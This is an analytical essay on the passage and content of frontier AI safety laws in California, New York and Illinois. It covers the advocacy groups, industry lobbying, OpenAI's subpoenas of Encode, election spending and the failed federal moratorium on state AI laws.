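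The audit requirement lasted less than seven weeks. In the California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the 2 September text, staff repeated the July list of improvements almost word for word but left out the audits. The requirement was therefore probably removed by 29 August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee finished with the bill. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the audits among the cuts made to address opponents' concerns, but did not name the opponents.

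The co-sponsors lost the audit requirement in negotiation, a few weeks after a committee had added it to the bill. The July analysis quotes a letter in which the Secure AI Project and allied groups list four of the working group's recommendations that the bill would carry out. The list omits third-party evaluation, which the working group also recommended. The co-sponsors may have wanted audits but thought they had no chance of getting them so soon after a veto. Illinois later put the audit requirement into its own law.

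### Models that never leave the company

A developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. A law that applied only on release would miss anything that went wrong during internal use. Revanur said that companies wanted the coverage of internal use removed, and that it stayed in the final bill "primarily" because Encode had negotiated hard.

The 8 July text of the bill already required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Under the final law, they instead send summaries of these assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Safety frameworks must still explain how the company manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

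In September the Chamber of Commerce and its allies also put pressure on the bill, calling the quarterly reports unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of them. This fits Revanur's account of the industry's position.

The documents do not show who saved the provision. The co-sponsors' side clearly wanted it, since the July letter specifically defends the duty to manage risks from internal use. But the working group had also recommended oversight of internal testing, and the committee's staff had argued that the most serious risks might appear well before release. Anthropic mentioned the confidential reports approvingly in its letter of support, and Wiener decided what to accept. Encode was certainly consulted and quite plausibly helped keep these words in the bill, but only Revanur's account supports the word "primarily".

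She also described the result, a little inaccurately, as a secure channel for employees to warn the state about internal models. Under the statute, the company submits the summaries. An employee in a safety role who is worried about an internal model would go to the attorney general under the whistleblower rules.

### The letter of 24 September

The final bill passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, and reached Newsom on 23 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The next day, Encode and Design It For Us, another youth coalition, led 23 organisations in a letter asking him to sign it (Encode, 2025).

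Youth groups and organisations concerned with children made up much of the list. The youth groups included the Young People's Alliance, the Center for Youth and AI and the Youth Power Project. The groups speaking for children and parents included Common Sense Media, the Children's Advocacy Institute, ParentsTogether Action and Mothers Against Media Addiction. Rights4Girls was the only signatory devoted to the rights of women or girls, and Suicide Awareness Voices of Education was the only clearly health-focused one. Neither NOW nor any medical association signed, and no medical association appeared among the bill's registered supporters in the committee's September analysis.

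Eighteen of the 23 signatories had already registered their support by then, so the letter added only five names. Its main purpose was probably to remind Newsom that families and young people were watching.

Citing the history of social media, the signatories wrote that technology companies had promised to connect people but had instead "irreparably damaged the lives of an entire generation", while policymakers failed to see what was coming. They said the same companies were now leading the race to build AI. This is a fair description of Google and Meta, but not of OpenAI or Anthropic, which never ran a big social network before they built chatbots.

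The signatories' best example was whistleblowing. Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar, two former Facebook employees, had publicly accused the company of failing to protect young users. The signatories suggested that the two might have come forward years earlier if they had had protections like those in SB 53.

But SB 53's new protection might not have covered them. Suppose an employee of an AI company today finds internal research showing that its chatbot makes eating disorders worse in thousands of teenagers. This is not a catastrophic risk under the law, because the harm does not come from a single incident. The employee would have to rely on older whistleblower laws, unless the company had also broken SB 53. Wiener seemed aware of this problem at the September hearing, where he mentioned models that had encouraged children to kill themselves and said this "may or may not" fall within the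 bill's definitions.

The second half of the letter is mostly the co-sponsors' text from July, and parts of it were out of date. It told Newsom that companies would report incidents to the attorney general, although the first page correctly named the Office of Emergency Services. It also cited a clause about how developers justify releasing a model, but by September that clause instead allowed companies to put the required information in a longer document. Newsom's staff had helped to negotiate the changes, so these errors can hardly have misled him, but they suggest that the signatories were endorsing the general idea of the bill more than its final wording.

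### The subpoenas from OpenAI

In early August 2025, while the bill was still in the Assembly, OpenAI served separate subpoenas on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). Calvin said a sheriff's deputy brought his subpoena to the door as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

The subpoenas were part of a lawsuit between OpenAI and Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and now runs a competitor, xAI. Musk was challenging OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. Encode had also criticised the conversion and filed a brief in the case.

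OpenAI asked for any documents about Musk's involvement in founding Encode, and for any communications between Encode, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin replied that there were none, according to the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #15*. The news report *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* describes another request, for everything Encode had on SB 53 or its "potential impact on OpenAI". Lawyers represented Encode for free, which Calvin said had saved it thousands of dollars or more.

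Revanur had told Chabria about the subpoena before the final votes, calling the suggested link to Musk "ridiculous and baseless". Calvin waited until October, after Newsom had signed the bill, to give a full account. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics, and wrote that Musk did not fund Encode, had never spoken to the group and was not behind SB 53. He also alleged that OpenAI had asked Newsom to "gut" the bill by exempting companies that worked with the federal government on evaluating AI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

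Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied the accusation of intimidation and said subpoenas were a standard way to gather information in any lawsuit. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a commercial competitor, because the group had supported Musk in court and had not "fully disclosed" its funding.

That is a good reason to ask about money. Musk had endorsed SB 1047, and a lawyer for OpenAI could reasonably wonder whether he was funding the next campaign. It is a much weaker reason to ask for every document about SB 53. Encode's messages to legislators would have been useful to any company trying to weaken the bill, whether or not they mentioned Musk. OpenAI had not registered as an opponent by September, but Revanur says its lobbyists were privately working against the bill. None of this proves that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, though a three-person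 group could hardly ignore the possibility.

The subpoenas did not stop the bill. Revanur said they made Encode worry that its conversations with legislators would leak, and that it had to take extra security measures at a critical stage of the negotiations. The subpoenas also made the group much better known, because Calvin's account of them attracted about 6 million views.

Her own public statement was mild. She agreed that OpenAI's concern about collusion was reasonable and said the company wanted to be a force for good. When her interviewer suggested this sounded like appeasement, she said Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists on every state bill and needed to be able to work with them. She says relations have improved since.

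### Who pays for Encode

Kwon's question about money is part of a wider charge that groups like Encode present their funders' opinions as those of young people. By mid-2026, Encode listed seven institutional funders on its website: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute, America's Promise Alliance, the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation, the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund and the We Are Family Foundation. It said it took no money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies.

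The list gives only examples, with no amounts and no names of individual donors, so a reader cannot tell whether the Future of Life Institute pays for 2% of Encode's work or half of it. Kwon was right that the disclosure was incomplete, at least by this later standard.

The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both have a strong interest in catastrophic risk. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, but that is very weak evidence that he was behind Encode ten years later. The fund's main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was also an early investor in Anthropic. Encode's policy excludes executives of AI companies but does not mention their investors. Tallinn's investment might be a better place to start looking for commercial influence than Musk's donation, particularly since Anthropic supported SB 53.

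Still, a shared interest does not show that a funder chose Encode's positions. Revanur says that using ChatGPT changed her mind about catastrophic risk. The grant dates would help test this, but they are not on the website.

Funders probably have the most influence through their choice of whom to support. They do not need to tell a youth group what to think if they can find one that already agrees with them and pay for its lobbyist. This is another reason not to treat Encode as representative of young people, and Revanur no longer claims that it is. It does not affect whether her arguments about internal models are correct.

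### Would California have passed a law anyway?

Revanur's interviewer raised the sceptic's argument that SB 53 might have passed whoever lobbied for it. The reasons given were that the bill was much weaker than SB 1047, and that by 2025 new reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had made people more worried about AI.

Revanur called these criticisms fair, said that opinion in Sacramento had shifted, and credited the working group with the "core bones" of SB 53. But she argued that the SB 1047 campaign had prepared for this one by building a coalition, familiarising legislators with frontier regulation and establishing a relationship with Wiener's office. It had also got the attention of Newsom, who convened the experts whose report became the basis of the new bill.

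The last of these points has the best support. Newsom announced the expert effort on the day he vetoed SB 1047, and Wiener used the resulting report to expand SB 53. Without SB 1047, there would probably have been no such report in June 2025.

There is less evidence that legislators had changed their minds. The Senate passed SB 1047 by 30 votes to 9 and the final SB 53 by almost the same margin, 29 to 8. In the Assembly, support rose from 48 votes to 59 and opposition fell from 16 to 7, but that may be only because the bill was weaker. Both houses had already been willing to regulate frontier AI in 2024. The governor's decision did change, but the new bill was based on his own experts' advice and had no ban on releasing dangerous models, no audits and much smaller penalties. His administration had also helped to negotiate it.

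The sceptic's argument about the weaker bill is therefore stronger than the one about the change in opinion. Revanur is probably right that SB 1047 made SB 53 possible, but everyone who worked on SB 1047 deserves credit for that, including Wiener, the other co-sponsors and the scientists who supported it. Without Encode, Wiener would still have had two co-sponsors, the governor's report and a legislature that had already passed a stronger bill, so California would probably still have a frontier AI law. Encode is more likely to have affected the law's details, most plausibly the confidential reports on internal models, which other negotiators might have given up along with the audits.

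## The New York and Illinois laws that followed

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a frontier AI law in December 2025, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed another on 6 July 2026. Legislators in both states took much of the final wording from California's SB 53. Illinois also enacted a requirement for annual independent audits, which California's negotiators had removed from SB 53. Parents and a specialist nonprofit, the Secure AI Project, feature in accounts of the two campaigns much more than doctors or women's organisations do.

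### The three laws compared

All three laws apply to the same companies and define catastrophic risk in the same way. They differ mainly in deadlines, penalties and outside checks, as a chart in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
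| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
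| Whistleblower protection in the law itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

Only a handful of models had passed the computing threshold when Pritzker signed. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a forecast that about 30 models will pass it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of these models may belong to companies with too little revenue to face the main duties, but the state offices that read the reports will probably get much busier.

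### How New York's bill came to resemble California's

State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, a former computer engineer, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Bores said he wrote it because AI companies had not kept safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023, according to *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, an October 2025 report by the AI policy news site Transformer. He showed the leading companies two drafts before introducing it.

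The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced in March 2025, required annual third-party audits, protected employees and contractors who reported dangers, and set penalties as a share of what a company had spent on computing power to train its models. By the time both houses passed the bill on 12 June, it no longer included the audits or the employee protections, and it capped penalties at $10 million and $30 million instead. The printed versions do not show who asked for these changes.

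Many people missed the cuts. In November, Dance/NYC's *Urge Govenor Hochul to Sign the RAISE Act for AI Protections* (2025) asked the arts organisation's members to support the bill partly because it "mandates third-party audits". Even a law firm's guide, Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), says that Hochul's later amendments removed the audits and the whistleblower section. But the New York State Senate's text of June 2025 contains neither, so both were cut before Hochul amended the bill.

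That text was still much stronger than SB 53. It prohibited a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon or through crimes the model committed with no meaningful human intervention. "Deploying" included most uses inside the company. The bill applied to companies based on their spending on computing power instead of their revenue, so it would probably have covered Safe Superintelligence, a startup that Transformer described as doing large training runs without earning revenue.

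Technology groups wanted Hochul to veto the bill. NetChoice, a trade association, compared it to holding a carmaker liable when a driver speeds (*NY RAISE Act Veto Request*, 2025). But carmakers are liable for faulty brakes, and the bill held a developer responsible for someone else's misuse only if the developer's actions were a substantial factor, the misuse was foreseeable and reasonable precautions could have prevented it. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, warned that the bill would damage New York's position as a centre of AI innovation.

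The American Innovators Network, a lobby for startups backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with New York lobbying firms. Transformer found that the network also spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Google showed the network's advertisements on the RAISE Act more than 6 million times.

New York's governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators enact the changes she requests the following year. Hochul offered the sponsors a complete rewrite that was almost word for word California's SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). After a stalemate, the sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Companies would have to describe "in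 detail" how they "handle" risks, whereas California's law requires them to describe how they "approach" them. The sponsors also won a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The agreed amendments to the New York bill removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and the spending threshold, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026.

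The new definition of an incident attracted less notice than the 72-hour deadline but may matter more, because the deadline is of limited use if few incidents qualify. The June text covered theft of a model, unauthorised use of it, or a model acting without a user's request, as long as the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The final law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's narrower list, under which theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Under the June text, OpenAI might have had to report the Medicare break-in.

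According to accounts of the negotiation, the technology industry wanted a weaker law. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wishes. Tech:NYC (2025), a local industry group, thanked Hochul and welcomed the alignment with California. Neither account links a company to a specific clause, so the clearest evidence of where the changes came from points to Hochul's office, which proposed the rewrite.

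Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country", which was debatable because New York had no whistleblower protection to match California's. But the new office can write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements without going back to the legislature. That power could be the sponsors' most valuable gain if the office uses it well.

### How Illinois got its audits

Senator Mary Edly-Allen's frontier AI bill became public on 13 May 2026 and passed the Senate eight days later by 52 votes to 5. The House later passed it unanimously.

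The audit requirement was the main point of dispute. At a hearing on 13 May, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Amendments the following week specified who could conduct audits, what an audit should include and how auditors would protect company secrets. They also postponed the audits and safety frameworks from 2027 to 2028. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* that the amendments drew on requests and recommendations from the state's emergency management agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans.

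The audit clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* opens with a sentence that closely follows the one in New York's March 2025 bill, including a 90-day grace period for companies that have just grown large enough to qualify. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, contained a similar requirement. Audit requirements had failed twice in California and once in New York before Illinois enacted one.

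Under the Illinois law, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people who know about frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published, but the developer may require auditors to read the material on its premises and may restrict their notes.

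Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. New York's March 2025 bill would have let the attorney general read the full report on request. The Illinois law allows redactions even in the copy its attorney general requests, so state officials may be unable to see the most important passage.

Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network told senators that audits would be expensive for startups with few or no lawyers. This objection is weak, since a startup wouldn't have to pay for an audit until its annual revenue reached $500 million. Kudon argued more persuasively that $500 million would come to seem a modest sum as the industry grew.

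Industry groups also called the audit requirement premature because no formal system existed for certifying AI auditors, according to NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as "one of the most important issues"* (2026). Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. But few firms would train AI auditors before any company had to hire one, and the delay until 2028 gives firms some time to train them.

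A longer-term worry is that companies will choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor with perhaps half a dozen possible clients in the country has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be hired again, even if its fee for this year's report is fixed.

### What an auditor can find

The auditor must report whether a company has "substantially complied" with the part of the law on safety frameworks. This means checking that the framework covers the ten required subjects, such as cybersecurity and the risks of models used inside the company, and that the company follows it. The auditor also reviews the reports that accompany new models and the confidential summaries for the state, and checks whether the company has made misleading statements about its risks. The audit also covers internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority.

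If a company promised to test a model before releasing it but skipped the test to meet a launch date, an auditor could find out by asking for the results. Without an audit, outsiders would learn of this only from a whistleblower or a leak.

But the company writes the framework. On the day of the signing, Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, told Capitol News Illinois that a company could do everything its framework promised, and the auditor could confirm this, while the model was "still a risky thing to have out in the world" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

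Suppose a company writes in its framework that five biologists will spend a day trying to get a new model to help them make a dangerous pathogen, and that it will release the model if they all fail. The auditor would check that five biologists spent a day on it. The company could pass the audit even if the model would have helped them on a second day.

Suppose a competitor promises to use fifty biologists for a month but finds only forty. Its testing is far more thorough, but its audit report might have to describe a deviation. Companies therefore have an incentive to promise less than they expect to do. Publishing the frameworks partly counters this, because researchers and journalists can compare them and criticise the weak ones, but the law sets no minimum standard for the tests.

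Wisor said outsiders should next evaluate the risks themselves and judge whether a model is ready for release. Companies would probably resist that much more strongly than they resisted an audit of paperwork, because it could delay a product.

### Who took part

The most visible New York campaigners without technical credentials were parents. On 12 December 2025, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, more than 150 of them sent her a letter asking her to approve it as the legislature had passed it. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, organised the letter with ParentsTogether. Some signatories had lost children to what they called the harms of chatbots and social media.

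As in California, the parents' letter compared AI with social media and gave a misleading account of the bill. The parents told Hochul that a company would have to hold back a model that "encourages self-harm in minors" until it had fixed the problem. The protection they wanted was reasonable, but the bill's release ban applied only to critical harm, and encouraging one teenager, or even fifty, to self-harm would not have met that definition.

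Hochul signed the bill only after legislators agreed to replace most of it the following year, so the parents did not get the law they had asked for. The day after the signing, a Tech Oversight Project (2025) press release credited parents with helping to push the bill "over the finish line". The parents may have made it harder for Hochul to refuse all concessions, and their letter came early enough to have had that effect. But City & State's account of the negotiation attributes the concessions to legislative leaders and does not mention the parents.

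Adam Billen of the youth group Encode publicly supported the bill and welcomed its passage in June, IAPP reported. The campaign group Accountable Tech (2025) said that youth activists from across the country had backed it. Labour groups, some startups and investors, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton also supported it. Women's and medical organisations are absent from these accounts, though some may have sent the legislature memoranda of support without coverage.

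The two Capitol News Illinois reports on SB 315 do not mention any youth, women's or health organisation, though some may have filed witness slips. There is good evidence that legislators consulted Secure AI. Wisor testified, and both reports describe his organisation as helping to shape the bill.

Curran, the Republican leader, had the best-documented influence on the bill's wording. He publicly asked who would be allowed to do an audit, and within a week the bill included an answer. Edly-Allen also had a reason to agree, since Republican votes would make the bill look less partisan.

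OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told senators in April that the company still preferred federal rules, but that Illinois, California and New York could create "a de facto national direction of travel" with similar laws. Legislators estimated that the three states made up about 40% of the US AI market. Support from two companies that the law would regulate made it much harder for opponents to argue that it would destroy the industry, and probably did more to produce a unanimous House vote than any letter from campaigners could have.

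Edly-Allen and the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, kept the audits in the bill with expert support from Secure AI, even though TechNet, a lobby for technology executives, was still objecting to them on 20 May. The companies' support does not explain why the audits survived, because either company could presumably have supported a bill without them. Among outside groups with a public interest in safety, Secure AI has the strongest claim to have made a difference in Illinois.

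### Whether each state made the next one easier

Encode has argued that each state's law made the next one easier to pass. That cannot fully explain New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, when California's SB 53 still contained only whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster. If California helped at that stage, it was through the debate over SB 1047.

SB 53 did help the bill's supporters with Governor Hochul. The day Newsom signed it, Gounardes and Bores said it proved that safeguards were "both necessary and possible" (*Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, 2025). Insiders told Transformer that an outright veto had become less likely. But SB 53 also made it harder for New York to get the law its legislators had passed, because it gave Hochul a weaker text to replace it with.

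The claim fits Illinois better. Its legislators could copy from the New York and California laws, which companies already had to prepare for. They took the 72-hour deadline, the higher penalties for repeat violations and the registration system from New York, and the whistleblower protection from California. But they did not copy everything that Gounardes and Bores had fought for. The Illinois law requires companies to say how they "approach" risks, but leaves out the words "in detail".

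Earlier laws also gave opponents of the audits an argument. Kudon told senators that the audits broke with the principle that three states should follow the same framework. Illinois legislators were willing to break with it, but those in a state with a weaker majority or a less determined sponsor might not be. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois also barred its local governments from making AI rules, so Chicago, for example, cannot pass a stricter version of the law.

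Other factors could also explain the three laws. Congress had not acted, and AI models had become more capable. Didech cited Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had said was too dangerous to release to the public because it could carry out cyberattacks. Illinois legislators might have acted because of Mythos even if California had done nothing. A proper test of Encode's claim would also have to include the states where frontier bills failed, since counting only the successes makes any trend look stronger.

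### The election campaign against Alex Bores

Bores ran for Congress in 2026 in the Manhattan district of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light regulation of AI, made him its first named target. Its donors included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the PAC had raised more than $100 million and become involved in nearly 30 races.

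The group and its affiliate spent about $8 million against Bores. Public First Action, a rival political group linked to Anthropic, spent about $11 million supporting him, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. Both sums were far more than anyone is known to have spent on the bill itself. The American Innovators Network's lobbying contracts and advertising in New York cost less than $500,000.

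On 23 June, Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%, City & State (2026) reported. The margin was small enough that $8 million of hostile advertising could have decided the result. But Lasher was Nadler's chosen successor, and Bores had more AI money on his side than against him. The attacks also made Bores nationally known, which may have won him some votes.

The result was not a defeat for the RAISE Act, because Lasher, also a member of the state Assembly, had co-sponsored it. If Leading the Future wanted to keep supporters of AI regulation out of Congress, the $8 million it spent did not achieve that, since Lasher was one too.

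It may instead have been meant as a warning to other politicians. Bores said in his concession speech that powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example". A state legislator who is thinking of sponsoring an AI bill might decide that a future run for Congress matters more. This effect would be very hard to measure, because nobody would see the bills that legislators chose not to introduce.

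Illinois offers some evidence that the attacks on Bores did not deter other legislators. Leading the Future had been attacking him for months when Illinois legislators passed SB 315 almost unanimously in May. But OpenAI supported that bill, even though Brockman was helping to pay for the attacks on Bores, who had written a similar one. Legislators could therefore vote for SB 315 without much fear of becoming the next target. A bill that the leading AI companies opposed would be a better test.

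Nationally, AI-related super PACs had spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections by late June. Groups that favour safety rules spent nearly $28 million and groups that oppose them spent $22 million, according to Transformer figures cited by Fortune (2026). Campaigners for AI regulation can no longer say that only their opponents are spending heavily. They also have a new problem, because voters who dislike AI companies choosing their representatives may object to Anthropic's influence as much as to Brockman's.

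## The coalition against a federal ban on state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Later attempts have come through a defence bill, an executive order and proposed federal laws, but by early December 2026 none had overridden a state frontier AI law. Parents, musicians, state officials and conservative family groups have opposed federal efforts to override state AI laws alongside AI safety groups such as Encode, although these groups care about different state laws.

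### The ten-year moratorium

The House of Representatives passed the moratorium on 22 May 2025 as a small part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with some exceptions. The bill included no federal safety rules to replace those laws.

The Senate needed a different version. Republicans were using a procedure called reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority but requires its provisions to affect federal spending or revenue. In June the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, therefore linked the ban to money. States that regulated AI would have lost access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Divided equally among the states, that is:

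$500 million ÷ 50 = $10 million per state

California could easily have given up $10 million to keep its laws. But the new money was part of BEAD, a much larger federal programme of broadband grants, and Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans worried the ban would put those grants at risk too. That risk would have been serious for a rural state.

Nearly 100 state AI laws were in force and legislators had proposed nearly 1,000 more, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Duffy reported in CNN's *US Senate Votes To Strike Controversial AI Regulation Moratorium* that the ban would have stopped states from enforcing many of them, including rules on sexual and political deepfakes. No state had a frontier AI law yet, but New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act while the Senate was considering the moratorium.

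### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

In May 2025, 40 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing the ban, as did 141 organisations in a separate letter. In early June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states sent their own letter. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said she had not known about the AI provision and would otherwise have voted no. On 27 June, 17 Republican governors, led by Trump's former press secretary Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the ban.

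The governors probably had more influence than the 141 organisations, because Republican senators needed almost all of their party's votes. The Senate passed the tax bill by 51 votes to 50 (Reuters, *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill*, 2025). One more Republican vote against it would have defeated the whole bill, and few senators would have taken that risk for a moratorium on AI laws.

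Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most important Republican doubter. Her state had passed a law in 2024 protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices, and she had spent years promoting a federal bill on children's online safety. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and to exempt state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. The exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, a condition that a company could have used to challenge almost any law that cost it money.

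Blackburn soon withdrew from the deal. She told MeriTalk that the new wording could let big technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She thought Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own on children's safety and online privacy. By the end of 30 June she was a lead sponsor of an amendment to remove the ban altogether, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's statement *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reported that the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins joined her. Cantwell defended state consumer protection laws, and other Republicans thought their own states' AI laws were worth keeping.

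The Senate voted to remove Cruz's provision shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July. Cruz himself joined the majority, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Tillis had just decided not to seek re-election, which he said gave him "pure freedom", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

The margin exaggerates the strength of the opposition. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the five-year version had momentum until Blackburn backed out. After that, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain from casting a losing vote. If she had stood by the deal, the same Senate might well have passed a five-year ban.

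### What each group had to lose

Sneha Revanur, Encode's president, told 80,000 Hours that the coalition included "family-first conservatives", mothers whose children had died after using AI companions, Nashville singers and Hollywood actors. Most of them were defending a particular state law or hoping to get one passed.

Parents had turned to state legislatures because Congress had done little about chatbots. Under a ten-year ban, a child who was eight in 2025 would have been an adult before a state could enforce new protections. The singers and actors wanted to keep the state laws that protected them, such as Tennessee's law on voices and California's laws on digital replicas. Attorneys general and governors were defending their own powers as well as the public. Conservative family groups such as the Institute for Family Studies distrusted technology companies and saw no reason for Congress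 to protect them from the states.

Women's organisations had good reason to oppose the moratorium, because it could have blocked state rules on sexual deepfakes. The federal Take It Down Act would have remained in force, but it does not ban nudification tools. Medical associations' interests were more mixed, since the AMA wanted state limits on AI prescribing but also less fragmented rules. Neither group features much in accounts of the Senate vote.

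### How Encode and its allies run the coalition

Encode claims on its website that it "built and still run[s]" the coalition. Adam Billen, its co-executive director, leads monthly coordination calls with hundreds of allies. Revanur also credits Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI's president in 2025 was Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helped found Public First, the political group that later backed Alex Bores.

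According to Revanur, the calls mostly build trust. An ally who dislikes a line in a bill can phone Encode to ask why it is there, and often ends up accepting it. Encode also limits what it will support in return. When a child-safety group asks it to back a bill, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, checks whether the bill would restrict free speech.

This is efficient for a coalition in which few members have lawyers who can read a 269-page bill, but it also gives Encode a lot of influence over what the others think a bill would do. A parents' group mainly wants protection from chatbots, while Encode has spent years on laws on frontier AI, so the two could reasonably judge the same compromise differently. The parents might not realise this if Encode explained the bill to them.

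Encode's claim to have built the coalition is only partly convincing. Governors and attorneys general have their own national associations and had little need for a youth-founded nonprofit to alert them that Congress was taking away their powers. Blackburn named children and creators, two of the coalition's main causes, but she had worked on both before Encode was well known. Revanur's more modest claim in the interview, that "not all" of the groups would have found each other without active coordination, is easier to believe. The calls were probably more useful after July 2025, when new proposals kept appearing and the groups had to respond quickly to each one.

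### Preemption without an act of Congress

In November 2025 Republican leaders considered adding a moratorium to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to oppose the idea. On 26 November a group of House members also wrote to the leaders of both parties, objecting to the moratorium and to related proposals for an executive order (Office of Congresswoman Matsui, 2025). The final bill did not include the moratorium.

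President Trump signed the executive order anyway, on 11 December. It told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the remaining broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, replied that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws. He was right that an order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law is invalid.

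xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before a court had ruled, Colorado replaced the Act with a weaker law based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. Pressure from the lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Colorado had already delayed the Act in 2025, and Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts when he signed it.

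But six months after the order, other states were increasingly passing AI laws, though more targeted ones than before, according to Levy's (2026) Associated Press report, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. Illinois enacted its audit law the following month.

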